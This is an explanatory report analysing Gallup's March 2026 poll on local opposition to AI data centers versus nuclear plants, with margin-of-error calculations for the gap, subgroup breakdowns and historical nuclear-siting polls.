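# Gallup's 2026 comparison of opposition to local AI data centers and local nuclear plants

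## What Gallup asked in March 2026 and what people answered

In March 2026, the polling company Gallup asked 1,000 American adults whether they would favor or oppose building an AI data center in their area, and asked the same about a nuclear power plant. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% opposed the data center and 53% opposed the nuclear plant. Two days after that article came out, Fortune (2026) wrote that people would rather live near a power plant than a data center, and The Decoder made the same claim in its headline, *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant*.

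### Data centers and the fights over where to build them

A data center is a large building that holds rows of computer servers and the storage, network equipment, power supply and cooling they need. Data centers have existed for decades, and email and online photo storage depend on them. In an AI data center, the computers train or run artificial intelligence systems. The type of data center now spreading fastest is the "hyperscale" center, which typically has at least 5,000 servers and covers tens of thousands to more than a million square feet, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*.

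A typical hyperscale data center built for AI uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the International Energy Agency expects the larger ones under construction to use 20 times that. Many cooling systems also need a lot of water, and American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. Utilities often have to upgrade the grid for a new center, and households can end up sharing the cost. Pew Research Center attributes to data centers an estimated $9.3 billion price increase for 2025-26 in the electricity market that stretches from Illinois to North Carolina. Average household bills there are expected to rise by $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. A new center may also bring construction jobs and tax revenue, which is why many states offer developers financial incentives.

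Hatfield (2026), in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, counted more than 3,000 operating centers in the United States as of February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. By then, residents in many of the places where developers wanted to build had begun to resist. Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, described crowded meetings in farming towns and suburbs where residents objected to rising electric bills, the loss of farmland and forest, server noise, diesel generators, and the risk that wells would run dry. Secrecy added to the opposition, as in Hermantown, Minnesota, where the city released emails showing that officials had known about a proposed campus for a year. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew a project that would have funded half the city's budget after messages to the town ran, by the mayor's count, "999 to one against." Some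 people in the industry told Levy that opponents were spreading falsehoods about pollution.

The usual source for the national scale of these disputes is Data Center Watch, a tracking project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Its *Data center opposition has consolidated* reported that projects worth at least $156 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for January to March 2026, the quarter in which Gallup conducted its interviews. State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of that year, and 14 states had proposals for a statewide moratorium, meaning a temporary ban. The dollar figures are rough because they combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still be built.

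Gallup's results don't show that the average American lived near a data center dispute or had thought much about the subject. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports a survey of 8,512 adults in late January, five weeks before Gallup started calling. A quarter had heard or read a lot about data centers, half had heard or read a little, and a quarter had heard or read nothing at all.

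### How Gallup ran the survey

Gallup asked both questions in its annual Environment survey, which interviewers conducted by telephone from March 2 to 18. The survey's topline document (Gallup, 2026) lists the exact wording of the questions, the percentage for each answer, and the method.

Gallup finds respondents by random digit dialing, which draws telephone numbers at random, so unlisted numbers are as likely to come up as listed ones. It sets quotas of 80% of interviews on cell phones and 20% on landlines. Because households share landlines, the interviewer picks the adult with the next birthday instead of always interviewing whoever answers the phone. People who mainly speak Spanish can do the interview in Spanish.

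The 1,000 people who agree to talk never match the country exactly, so Gallup weights their answers. As a hypothetical example, if women made up 45% of the interviews but 51% of adults, each woman's answer would count as 51/45, or about 1.13 answers, and each man's as 49/55, or about 0.89. Gallup weights simultaneously for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density, party identification and type of phone. Most of the target figures come from government surveys and the census. Censuses don't record party identification, so for that target Gallup uses the average of its own three latest polls.

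Gallup gives the survey a margin of error of ±4 percentage points. The margin of error is the range within which random sampling would put a result 95 times in 100: if Gallup had repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in every 100 results would have landed within 4 points of the figure it would get by interviewing every adult in the country in the same way. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin would be

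1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points. Gallup's margin is wider because it allows for the weighting. When some answers count for more than others, the sample carries less information than its size suggests, and ±4 is about what a simple random sample of 600 people would give.

With the margin of error, opposition is between 67% and 75% for the data center and between 49% and 57% for the nuclear plant. It is safe to say that a majority opposes the data center. A majority probably opposes the nuclear plant too, though an even split is within the margin of error.

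Gallup asked the same 1,000 people both construction questions, so no difference between the results can come from having reached different people. It asks some other questions of only a random half of the sample, and a result from 500 people has a margin of error of ±6 points. The margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling. Gallup warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of polling can introduce further error, which no formula can quantify.

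### The two questions

Gallup first asked about local nuclear plants in 2001. It had never asked about data centers until March 2026, and it noted in the May article that the new question's wording parallels the nuclear one. In both, the interviewer asks whether the person would, overall, "strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, or strongly oppose" a construction project and gives a reason for it. The nuclear question is about building a nuclear plant "in your area" and describes the plant as one way of supplying the country with electricity. The other is about building a data center "in your area" and gives its purpose as supporting American "artificial intelligence, or AI, technology."

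The paired questions have the same structure and answer options, and the same people answer them about different facilities. This pairing is the best feature of the design, but it is imperfect because each question ends by saying what the facility is for, and electricity and AI are not equally popular. A person who dislikes AI has a reason to oppose the data center even without concerns about water or noise.

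Gallup offers no middle option such as "neither favor nor oppose," and the interviewer does not read out "no opinion." Gallup records that answer only for people who say they don't know or refuse to answer. This pushes people with weak views to pick a side. It probably matters more for the data center question, given how many people had told Pew in January that they had heard nothing about data centers.

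Gallup rotated the two questions, so some people were asked about the nuclear plant first and others about the data center first. The first answer can affect the second. Someone who has just opposed a nuclear plant may find a data center mild by comparison, or may be more inclined to oppose it too. The published percentages are averages over both orders.

Earlier questions in the interview could still have affected the answers. The two items were numbers 50 and 51 in a survey about the environment. In question 14, people rated how much they worried about a list of environmental problems, including the environmental impact of AI data centers (46% worried a great deal and 24% a fair amount). In question 49, which appears in the topline that Gallup (2026) released in April, they said whether the country should put more or less emphasis on each of six energy sources, including nuclear power.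 So if the interviews followed the numbering, people had already been presented with data centers as a possible environmental problem and nuclear power as a possible source of energy. This may have slightly reduced support for the data center, but we can't tell from the published figures because everyone took the same survey.

Two other features of the wording matter for the claim about where people would rather live. Gallup did not define "your area," so each person had to decide whether it meant a street, a town or a county, and could use a different distance for each facility. A person could easily picture a nuclear plant 15 miles away and a data center at the edge of the subdivision. Phrases common in the coverage, such as "in their neighborhood" and "in their backyard," are narrower than what Gallup asked. The question is also about construction, which brings years of trucks and changes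 the landscape. People can object to that without minding a plant that has stood nearby since before they moved in.

Gallup asked about each facility separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Since 71% opposed the data center and 53% opposed the nuclear plant, at least 24% must have opposed both. The share could be as high as 53%, if everyone who opposed the nuclear plant also opposed the data center. We don't know which facility these people would choose if they had to. We can only guess that those who strongly opposed one and somewhat opposed the other would choose the one they opposed less.

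### The answers

The table shows the full national results from the topline that Gallup published with the data center article.

| Answer | AI data center (%) | Nuclear plant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7 | 18 |
| Somewhat favor | 20 | 27 |
| Somewhat oppose | 23 | 19 |
| Strongly oppose | 48 | 34 |
| No opinion | 3 | 2 |
| **Total favor** | **27** | **45** |
| **Total oppose** | **71** | **53** |

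Below, "local opposition" means the total in the last row, which covers everyone who somewhat or strongly opposes building the facility in their area. "Strong opposition" covers only those who chose "strongly oppose." The two facilities differ on both measures. Strong opponents outnumber strong supporters by almost seven to one for the data center and by about two to one for the nuclear plant. The country as a whole is close to evenly divided on the nuclear plant.

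Only 3% had no opinion on a data center in their area, although 25% of respondents in Pew's January survey had heard nothing about data centers. Awareness is unlikely to have grown that much in the five weeks between the surveys. Many people must have formed their opinion during the call, from the words "data center" and "artificial intelligence" and whatever they associate with them. Those are still real answers, and people may well react the same way when they first hear of a local proposal. But the answers are less settled than one might assume from the 71% figure, and more likely to depend on how the question is worded.

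The five data center answers add up to 101% because Gallup rounds each figure to a whole number. For example, exact shares of 6.8%, 19.8%, 22.7%, 48.1% and 2.6% would add up to 100% but round to the five numbers in the table. In both columns, the totals for and against equal the sums of the rows above them, though rounding can make a published total differ by a point from the sum of its parts.

### When the results came out

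Gallup published the nuclear figure on April 22 in the topline for *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026), an article about which energy sources Americans want the country to emphasize. It published the data center result on May 13 in an article by Jones, who compared it with the nuclear figure and added that opposition to a local nuclear plant had never been higher than 63%. Jones's article also gives people's reasons for favoring or opposing data centers, but those come from a separate web survey in April, not from the 1,000 telephone interviews.

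Gallup edited the May article on July 20, 2026. The page's metadata include the date of the edit but no description of it. The edited page's summary still includes the main finding, that seven in 10 Americans are opposed and 48% are strongly opposed.

Gallup does not appear to have asked either question again by early December. In June, its *Energy* topic page still listed the two articles first and had no newer results for either question. Gallup would be most likely to repeat the questions in its next Environment survey, but it may not, since it left out the nuclear question for 19 years after 2007. For data centers, Gallup has only the March 2026 result, so there is no trend to report. That result predates the November midterm elections, when, as Hatfield reports, people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers.

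## How to measure the gap between the two answers

The gap is local opposition to the data center minus local opposition to the nuclear plant, or 71 − 53 = 18 percentage points. Gallup's ±4 margin of error applies to a single result, such as the 71%, so the margin for the difference between two results must be calculated separately.

Two rules of thumb exist for the margin of error on a gap between two percentages, but neither quite fits here, because Gallup asked the same people two different questions. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends roughly doubling the published margin for one candidate's lead over another in an election poll, which would give ±8 points here. Doubling suits two answers to the same question, because a sample with too many supporters of one candidate usually has too few of the other. For two separate polls, *The ‘Margin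 of Error’ for Differences in Polls* (Franklin, 2002) gives a factor of only 1.41, or about ±5.6 points here. The factor is smaller because two unrelated errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions.

Even so, ±8 points is a safe upper limit, because the error in a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate errors. The 18-point gap is well beyond that, which is enough to show that it is real. The exact calculation is still useful because it depends on how many people opposed both facilities, and that number affects what we can learn about individuals from the poll.

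### Who opposed which facility

Gallup published the totals in the table below but not the four cells, so each cell has a range of possible values. "Didn't oppose" covers people who favored the facility and the 2% or 3% with no opinion.

| | Opposed the nuclear plant | Didn't oppose the nuclear plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposed the data center** | 24–53% | 18–47% | 71% |
| **Didn't oppose the data center** | 0–29% | 0–29% | 29% |
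| **Total** | 53% | 47% | 100% |

The share who opposed both can't exceed the 53% who opposed the nuclear plant. It must be at least 24% because 71% opposed the data center, and at most 47% could have done so without also opposing the nuclear plant.

By the same reasoning, the share of people who opposed only the data center is between 18% and 47%. The maximum is 47% because that is the share who didn't oppose the nuclear plant. The minimum is 18% because the plant's opponents can account for at most 53 of the 71 points of opposition to the data center. The share who opposed only the nuclear plant is between zero and 29%, since only 29% didn't oppose the data center.

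If the share who opposed both goes up by one point, the shares who opposed only the data center and only the nuclear plant each go down by one point, so the difference between them stays at 18 points. The share who opposed both could be as high as 53%, with 18% opposing only the data center and nobody opposing only the nuclear plant. It could be as low as 24%, with 47% opposing only the data center and 29% opposing only the nuclear plant.

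The 18-point gap is therefore only the minimum share of Americans who oppose a local data center but not a local nuclear plant. The true share could be more than twice that, if a large minority oppose the nuclear plant but not the data center. At least 16% opposed the data center and favored the nuclear plant, since the 71% who opposed the first and the 45% who favored the second add up to 116%. These limits apply to Gallup's weighted sample. Rounding can move them by a point, and they are subject to sampling error.

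### The margin of error for the gap

Call the share who opposed only the data center b and the share who opposed only the nuclear plant c. Give each person a score of 1 for opposing only the data center, −1 for opposing only the nuclear plant, and 0 for opposing both or neither. The average score is b − c, which is the gap. The average of the squared scores is b + c, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, and dividing by the number of people, n, gives the variance of the average itself:

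variance of the gap = (b + c − (b − c)²) / n

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. Huang's *STAT 226 Lecture 25*, slides for a University of Chicago statistics course, derives the same formula from the probabilities of the four cells.

Because of the weighting, n should be the effective sample size instead of 1,000. This is the size of a simple random sample with the same ±4 margin:

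n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.04)² ≈ 600

The result is approximate because Gallup rounds its margins of error. A reported ±4 could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the effective sample could be about 475 to 785. Gallup also reports ±6 for half samples, which could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5 points. If weighting affects the halves and the whole equally, that implies an effective sample of about 455 to 635 for the whole. The effective sample is therefore probably between 475 and 635, and 600 is a reasonable figure to use.

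The next table gives the margin for the two extremes and for the case in between, where opposing one facility makes a person neither more nor less likely to oppose the other. In that case, the share who opposed both is 0.71 × 0.53, or 38%.

| | Opposed both | Only the data center (b) | Only the nuclear plant (c) | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overlap | 53% | 18% | 0% | 18 ± 3.1 |
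| Unrelated answers | 38% | 33% | 15% | 18 ± 5.4 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 24% | 47% | 29% | 18 ± 6.8 |

Even in the worst case, the gap is between 11 and 25 points. With an effective sample of 475, the largest margin of error would be ±7.7 points, which is still smaller than the gap. Weighting can also affect a difference between two results more or less than it affects a single result, but the gap would fall within its margin of error only if Gallup's 1,000 interviews carried no more information than a simple random sample of 86 people.

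Statisticians often use McNemar's test for data like these. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) explains that the standard version uses only the people whose two answers differ. If equal shares of the country opposed each facility, each of those people would be as likely to oppose only the data center as only the nuclear plant, like a coin toss. With an effective sample of 600 and the smallest possible overlap, 456 people gave different answers, and 282 of them opposed only the data center. A fair coin tossed 456 times would land on the same side at least 282 times less than once in a million tries.

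The true margin is probably toward the lower end of the range. When people who give one answer are also more likely to give the other, the errors in the two results tend to go in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Huang uses an example from the 2000 General Social Survey, which asked 1,144 people whether they would pay higher taxes to help the environment and whether they would accept a lower standard of living. About 31% said yes to taxes and 29% to a lower standard of living. Of the second group, 68% would also pay higher taxes, compared with 16% of everyone else. Treating the results as two separate samples would give a margin of ±3.8 points for the difference, but the correct margin is ±2.6 points.

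Opposition to data centers and opposition to nuclear plants probably overlap in this way too, though the evidence is thin. In a separate survey, Caltech researchers found that supporters of nuclear energy were also more supportive of local data centers. In Gallup's poll, women and Democrats were more opposed to both facilities than men and Republicans were. If the association is positive, at least 38% of respondents opposed both, at most 33% opposed only the data center, at most 15% opposed only the nuclear plant, and the margin of error for the gap is between ±3 and about ±5 points.

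Franklin gives a nearly identical formula for comparing two answers to a single question, with the two percentages in place of b and c. Entering the 71% who oppose data centers and the 53% who oppose nuclear plants produces a margin of about ±9 points, which is too wide because the formula assumes that nobody is in both groups. The formula does work for comparing supporters and opponents of the nuclear plant. Opponents lead by 8 points, 53% to 45%, with a margin of ±7.9. Rounding could decide whether that lead is outside the margin, so the evidence that Americans oppose nuclear plants on balance is much weaker than the evidence that they oppose data centers more than nuclear plants.

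### The table that would settle the overlap

A cross-tabulation of question 50 (the nuclear plant) by question 51 (the data center) would replace these ranges with actual figures. Gallup would need to publish only one of the four cells, because the totals determine the other three. A table with all the answer options would be better, since it would also show how many people strongly opposed one facility and only somewhat opposed the other.

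Gallup does publish such tables for other pairs of questions. Brenan, for example, reported that 71% of people who want more emphasis on nuclear energy favor a nuclear plant in their area, and that 86% of those who want less emphasis oppose one. (That 71% has nothing to do with the 71% who oppose data centers.)

Outside researchers may be able to make the table themselves. The Environment survey is part of the Gallup Poll Social Series, a set of surveys that Gallup runs in the same months every year. William & Mary Libraries' *Gallup GPSS Polling Series*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists files from the series that contain each respondent's answers. The combined files include only questions that Gallup has asked in more than one year, so they would leave out the data center question for now. According to the guide, data from single surveys may be available through Roper, an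 archive of opinion polls.

### Strong opposition and strong support

The same calculation works for any other answer. The margin in each row of this table depends on how many people gave that row's answer about both facilities.

| Answer | AI data center (%) | Nuclear plant (%) | Difference (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 48 | 34 | +14 | ±2.8 to ±7.2 |
| Somewhat oppose | 23 | 19 | +4 | ±1.6 to ±5.2 |
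| Strongly favor | 7 | 18 | −11 | ±2.5 to ±3.9 |

The differences in strong opposition and strong support are too large to be due to chance. The 4-point difference in "somewhat oppose" might be due to chance, depending on the overlap. Strong opposition accounts for 14 of the 18 points in the gap.

Opponents of the data center were about as intense as opponents of the nuclear plant. Of the people who opposed the data center, 68% did so strongly (48% of respondents out of 71%), compared with 64% for the nuclear plant (34% out of 53%). The data center has more strong opponents mainly because it has more opponents. Jones described the opposition to data centers as especially intense, which is fair as a description of the 48% but not as a comparison between the two groups of opponents.

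The supporters differ more. Of the people who favored the nuclear plant, 40% favored it strongly, compared with 26% for the data center. Very few people are enthusiastic about a local data center, while a sizable group is enthusiastic about a local nuclear plant.

Strong opposition was 48% for the data center and 34% for the nuclear plant. Because these figures add up to less than 100%, the share who strongly opposed both could be anywhere from 0% to 34%. At least 14% strongly opposed the data center without strongly opposing the nuclear plant.

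### How the gap varies between groups

Gallup breaks down the answers to both questions by sex, race, age, education, party and household income. The table below adds "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose" for each group and subtracts the nuclear total from the data center total.

| Group | AI data center (%) | Nuclear plant (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | **71** | **53** | **18** |
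| Men | 68 | 38 | 30 |
| Women | 76 | 67 | 9 |
| White | 73 | 49 | 24 |
| Non-white | 69 | 58 | 11 |
| Age 18–34 | 74 | 47 | 27 |
| Age 35–54 | 73 | 49 | 24 |
| Age 55 and over | 69 | 59 | 10 |
| College graduate | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| Some college | 72 | 55 | 17 |
| High school or less | 70 | 51 | 19 |
| Republican | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Independent | 74 | 54 | 20 |
| Democrat | 75 | 57 | 18 |
| Income under $50,000 | 71 | 56 | 15 |
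| Income $50,000–100,000 | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| Income over $100,000 | 67 | 45 | 22 |

These figures are much less precise than the national ones. Each gap comes from four rounded numbers, so rounding alone can shift it by as much as 2 points. The sampling error is also larger. Men and women each make up about half the sample, so the margin for a single result in either group should be close to the ±6 points Gallup gives for half samples. For a group with a quarter of the sample, it would be about ±8. Young people and minorities are less likely to respond to polls, according to Pew Research Center, so results for them often rest on fewer interviews than their share of the population would suggest. With this many groups to compare, a few differences will also look large by chance.

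In every group, more people oppose the data center than the nuclear plant, but the size of the gap varies a lot, mostly because opposition to the nuclear plant does. Opposition to the data center ranges from 63% to 76%, while opposition to the nuclear plant ranges from 38% to 67%. Every group with less than 50% opposition to the nuclear plant has a gap of at least 20 points, and every group with 55% or more has a gap of at most 18. Chance produces some of this pattern, because a nuclear figure that is too low by chance also makes the gap too large. But chance can't explain the biggest contrast, between men and women.

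The gap is 30 points among men and 9 among women. The margin of error for that 21-point difference is only about ±13, even if the overlap is as small as possible in both groups. The gap is smaller among women because so many of them oppose both facilities. Women were 29 points more opposed than men to the nuclear plant and 8 points more opposed to the data center. If women opposed the nuclear plant only as much as men did, and their view of the data center stayed the same, their gap would be 38 points, larger than the men's.

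Other results suggest that men and women differ mainly on nuclear power. In the same Gallup poll, 61% of men and 31% of women wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. Pew Research Center found a similar split in the United States, 74% to 44%, with the same pattern in both parties. In its international survey from 2019 and 2020, men were more favorable than women to using more nuclear power in 18 of 20 places. Caltech found no difference between men's and women's support for data centers. Gallup's 8-point difference in opposition to them is only just outside the margin of error of about ±7, although the 12-point difference in strong opposition (55% of women and 43% of men) is clearer.

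The 9-point gap among women is not very certain. Its margin of error is between about ±3 and ±8.5 points, and with rounding the gap could be as small as 7. Women probably do oppose a local data center more than a local nuclear plant, but the poll leaves some doubt about that, while it leaves no doubt that men do.

The differences by age and race go in the same direction but are less certain. People aged 55 and over were 12 points more opposed to the nuclear plant than adults under 35 and 5 points less opposed to the data center, so the gap is 27 points for the younger group and 10 for the older. Non-white respondents were 9 points more opposed to the nuclear plant than white respondents and 4 points less opposed to the data center, so the gap is 24 points for white respondents and 11 for non-white respondents. With a small overlap, the margins of error for these comparisons would be about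 as large as the differences. Jones sees no meaningful difference by age or race in opposition to data centers, so any variation in the gap must again come mostly from opposition to nuclear power.

Party makes almost no difference to the gap, which is 20 points for both Republicans and independents and 18 for Democrats. Democrats were more opposed than Republicans to both facilities, by 12 points for the data center and 14 for the nuclear plant, so the two differences nearly cancel out. The similarity in the gaps is a little surprising, because 56% of Democrats and only 27% of Republicans worry a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers.

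Anyone recalculating the party figures should take all the numbers from the topline. Brenan reported that 59% of Democrats opposed a local nuclear plant, but she counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it. The topline lists independents separately and gives 57%. Subtracting a figure that includes leaners from one that doesn't would compare different groups of people.

For some groups, Gallup published results only for the data center, so we can't calculate a gap. According to Jones, 76% of people in the Midwest and 75% in the South opposed a local data center, compared with 68% in the East and 63% in the West. The Midwest and the West differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±11. That margin applies to two regions chosen in advance, but these are the highest and lowest of four, which makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance.

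Opposition to the data center varies more with worry about the environment than with region or any of the characteristics in the table. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed the data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. Worry about the availability and affordability of energy made less difference, with 73% of those who worry opposed and 65% of those who don't. Without matching figures for the nuclear plant, it is impossible to tell whether people who worry about the environment have a larger gap between their two answers than everyone else or just oppose both facilities more.

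## How to use Gallup's nuclear trend as a benchmark

A first result on a new question is hard to judge by itself. Finding that 71% of people oppose a data center in their area could mean that data centers are exceptionally unpopular, or that people object to almost any large construction project near home. Gallup had no earlier data center results, so Jones used its nuclear trend as a benchmark. Gallup has measured opposition to a local nuclear plant six times since 2001, and Jones compared the data center result with the highest of those readings, 63%.

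The 18-point gap depends on what people thought of nuclear plants in March 2026, which could have been an unusually good month for nuclear power. The trend lets readers compare that month with others. The table gives the six results from Gallup's topline and the sample size for each.

| March of | Oppose (%) | Strongly oppose (%) | People asked | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 63 | 44 | about 530 | about ±5 |
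| 2004 | 59 | 37 | about 500 | ±5 |
| 2005 | 63 | 44 | about 500 | ±5 |
| 2006 | 55 | 37 | 498 | ±5 |
| 2007 | 59 | 44 | 1,009 or about half that | ±3 or ±5 |
| 2026 | 53 | 34 | 1,000 | ±4 |

Gallup always asked the question in March with the same wording, so the readings are comparable. From 2001 to 2007, opposition to local nuclear plants averaged 60% and strong opposition averaged 41%. Both were lowest in 2026.

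### How nuclear plants became unwelcome neighbors

Being more unpopular than a nuclear plant sounds significant because nuclear plants are the usual example of something people want but not near them. In *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy*, Carroll (2006) used them to explain the phrase "not in my backyard." That year, 56% of Americans favored using nuclear energy, but only 42% favored a plant in their area.

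Americans were not always so opposed to local nuclear plants. Rankin (1981) reviewed 228 surveys in *Nuclear power and the public*. In one series, three research firms working for the same sponsor asked people whether a nuclear plant would be all right with them if their area had to have a new power plant. The share who said yes fell from 57% in 1971 to 28% in 1980, while the share against it rose from 25% to 63%.

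Gallup also has an older question, which isn't part of the trend that Jones cited. It asked whether people would be against building a nuclear plant "in this area," which the interviewer defined as "within five miles of here." According to Gallup's look back at its archives, 45% were against a plant in June 1976, 60% in April 1979 and 73% in June 1986. Rankin gives the exact wording for the first two surveys. Gallup probably used the same wording in 1986, since it shows all three surveys in one table with the same answers ("against" and "not against").

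The 1979 survey took place days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released some radiation. The 1986 survey came two months after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Gallup connects the increases to these accidents. The timing fits for Chernobyl, but there is evidence that much of the earlier increase came before Three Mile Island. In October 1978, five months before that accident, the pollster Louis Harris asked about a plant within five miles of people's communities, and 55% were opposed. In January 1980, 56% were. Resources for the Future, a research institute that reviewed the polls at the time, described the 1978 result as a sharp reversal of Harris's findings in previous years and said a CBS News/New York Times poll shortly after the accident found almost no further change. The accident had a clearer effect on views of nuclear power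 in general. According to Rankin, opposition to building more plants in the country rose from about 28% before the accident to about 42% afterwards.

Ansolabehere and Konisky (2012) write in *The American Public's Energy Choice* that Three Mile Island legitimated existing protests against several prominent nuclear projects. Those protests grew out of fears about safety, which the Cold War fear of nuclear attack had made worse. After the accident, development of new plants nearly stopped for three decades. Their surveys from 2002 to 2010 suggest why nuclear power stayed unpopular. They asked people how expensive and how harmful to the environment they thought each energy source was, and whether the country should use more or less of it. Perceived harm predicted people's preferences better than perceived cost for every source, and its influence was greatest for coal and nuclear power. The harm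 people had in mind was mostly local pollution and health effects, and had little to do with their views on global warming.

Nuclear waste was a large part of the problem. *Public Attitudes Toward America's Energy Options* (Ansolabehere, 2007) reports a February 2007 survey of 1,200 people in which only 28% thought nuclear waste could be stored safely for long periods. Two-thirds said they would support a significant expansion of nuclear power if there were effective storage. The federal government had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national waste storage site, and Nevada was fighting the decision in court.

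Ansolabehere also asked people how they would feel about several kinds of facility within 25 miles of their house, so the survey is the best available guide to how nuclear plants compared with other projects.

| Facility within 25 miles, February 2007 | Oppose (%) | Strongly oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 23 | 7 |
| Natural gas power plant | 53 | 20 |
| Underground storage of carbon dioxide | 62 | 38 |
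| Coal power plant | 75 | 41 |
| Nuclear power plant | 75 | 54 |

These results help with a problem Rankin pointed out in 1981. People who oppose a nuclear plant within five miles might also oppose a steel mill or an aluminum smelter, in which case their answer is weak evidence of their views on nuclear power. He suggested asking about different industries and comparing the answers. Ansolabehere's figures vary a great deal between facilities, and only 10% of people opposed all five. But a nuclear plant was no more unpopular than a coal plant, though more of its opponents felt strongly. At 71% opposition, data centers would have ranked close to both and well above a gas plant, but the comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently.

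### Comparing 71% with 63%

The 71% and the 63% come from different people in different years, so the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, not the margin given by the method for paired questions. The 2026 survey had a margin of ±4 points, but we still need the margins for 2001 and 2005, the years when Gallup found 63%.

Gallup asked only half of its respondents about local nuclear plants in 2001, 2004, 2005 and 2006, so it probably did the same in 2007. *Public Opinion on Energy Policy, 1974-2006*, a review of energy polls by Bolsen and Cook, marks the 2001, 2005 and 2006 readings as half samples. Carlson's *Public Warm to Nuclear Power, Cool to Nearby Plants* gives the two halves in 2005 as 494 and 510 people, with a margin of error of ±5 points. An earlier Carlson article, *Public: Nuclear Plants OK, but Not Around Here* (2004),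 reports that the 2004 reading also came from a half sample. The 2007 reading is less certain because Gallup (2007) gives a total sample of 1,009 for the survey without mentioning the question about local plants.

The margin for the difference between 71% and 63% is therefore

√(4² + 5²) ≈ 6.4 points.

Opposition to data centers is 8 points above the previous high for nuclear plants, which is not much more than chance could produce. Because of rounding, the unrounded difference could be as small as 7 points. Gallup's older margins may also be too narrow. Gallup says in its recent reports that the margins allow for weighting, but it doesn't say so in the older ones. With the ±6 that Gallup now gives for half samples, the margin for the difference would be 7.2 points.

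The result looks safer for two other reasons. Gallup found 63% in two separate samples, and their average has a margin of only about ±3.5 points, which reduces the margin for the difference to 5.3 points. Also, the highest of several readings is more likely to be too high by chance than too low, so the real peak in those years was probably a little under 63%. The difference from the 2001–2007 average is clearer still, at 11 points (71% versus 60%) with a margin of less than 5.

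The 48% who strongly opposed a local data center are only 4 points above the previous high of 44% for a nuclear plant, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6.4 points. Gallup found 44% in three different years, but even combining those years leaves a margin of nearly 5 points. We can say that strong opposition to data centers was higher than the 2001–2007 average of 41% for nuclear plants, but not that it set a record.

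Most changes within the nuclear trend are also too small to interpret. A change between two half samples has to exceed about 7 points to be outside the margin of error, and only the fall in opposition from 63% in 2005 to 55% in 2006 does. That fall was probably real, because support for expanding the use of nuclear energy, which Gallup asked about separately, rose from 43% in 2003 to 55% in 2006, before falling to 50% in 2007. Gallup thought rising gas prices might explain the unusually high 2006 figure.

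### The 19 years without a reading

Gallup's nuclear trend isn't a good record of how high opposition has been, because it has five readings from 2001 to 2007 and then none until 2026. The gap includes the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant and 2016, the year Gallup found nuclear energy least popular.

Other pollsters asked about local plants after Fukushima. *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (ABC News/Washington Post, 2011) reports that in a poll from the month after the accident, 67% opposed a nuclear plant within 50 miles of their home, including 59% who strongly opposed one. The Civil Society Institute (2011) commissioned a poll of 814 people within a week of the accident, which also found 67% opposed to a new reactor within 50 miles. In a CNN poll that March, 60% didn't want a plant in their community, according to Wojtowicz's *Nuclear Energy*.

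Total opposition may not have risen much, since the ABC News/Washington Post figure had been 63% in 2009 and 64% in 2005. But those two figures aren't fully comparable with the 2011 one, because in the earlier polls interviewers asked only supporters of nuclear power about a nearby plant, and the pollsters counted all opponents of nuclear power as opposing one. The 2005 figure is also suspicious because it is identical to the result for building nuclear plants anywhere (34% in favor, 64% opposed). That would mean practically no supporter of nuclear power minded having a plant within 50 miles, whereas about a third did in 2009.

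The 59% who strongly opposed a local nuclear plant in 2011 matter more for the comparison with data centers. That figure came from a half sample and has a margin of error of about ±5 points, but it is still 11 points higher than the 48% who strongly opposed a local data center in 2026. The question was worded differently, and Japan's reactors were in the news in 2011. Even so, the 2011 figure is a good reason not to call the strength of feeling about data centers unprecedented.

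The missing reading from 2016 may be a bigger problem. Gallup separately asks whether people favor nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S.," without mentioning their own area. Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, reported that 54% were opposed, the highest since Gallup first asked that question in 1994. In all four years when Gallup published results for both questions, opposition to a local plant was much higher than opposition to nuclear energy in general.

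| March of | Oppose nuclear energy (%) | Oppose a local plant (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 48 | 63 | 15 |
| 2004 | 39 | 59 | 20 |
| 2005 | 43 | 63 | 20 |
| 2006 | 38 | 55 | 17 |

The average difference is 18 points. If it was the same in 2016, 72% of Americans (54 + 18) opposed a local nuclear plant that year. The difference may be smaller when nuclear energy is less popular, as it was in 2001. Fitting a straight line to the four pairs allows for this and gives 69% for 2016. Both estimates are above 63% and about as high as the 71% for data centers.

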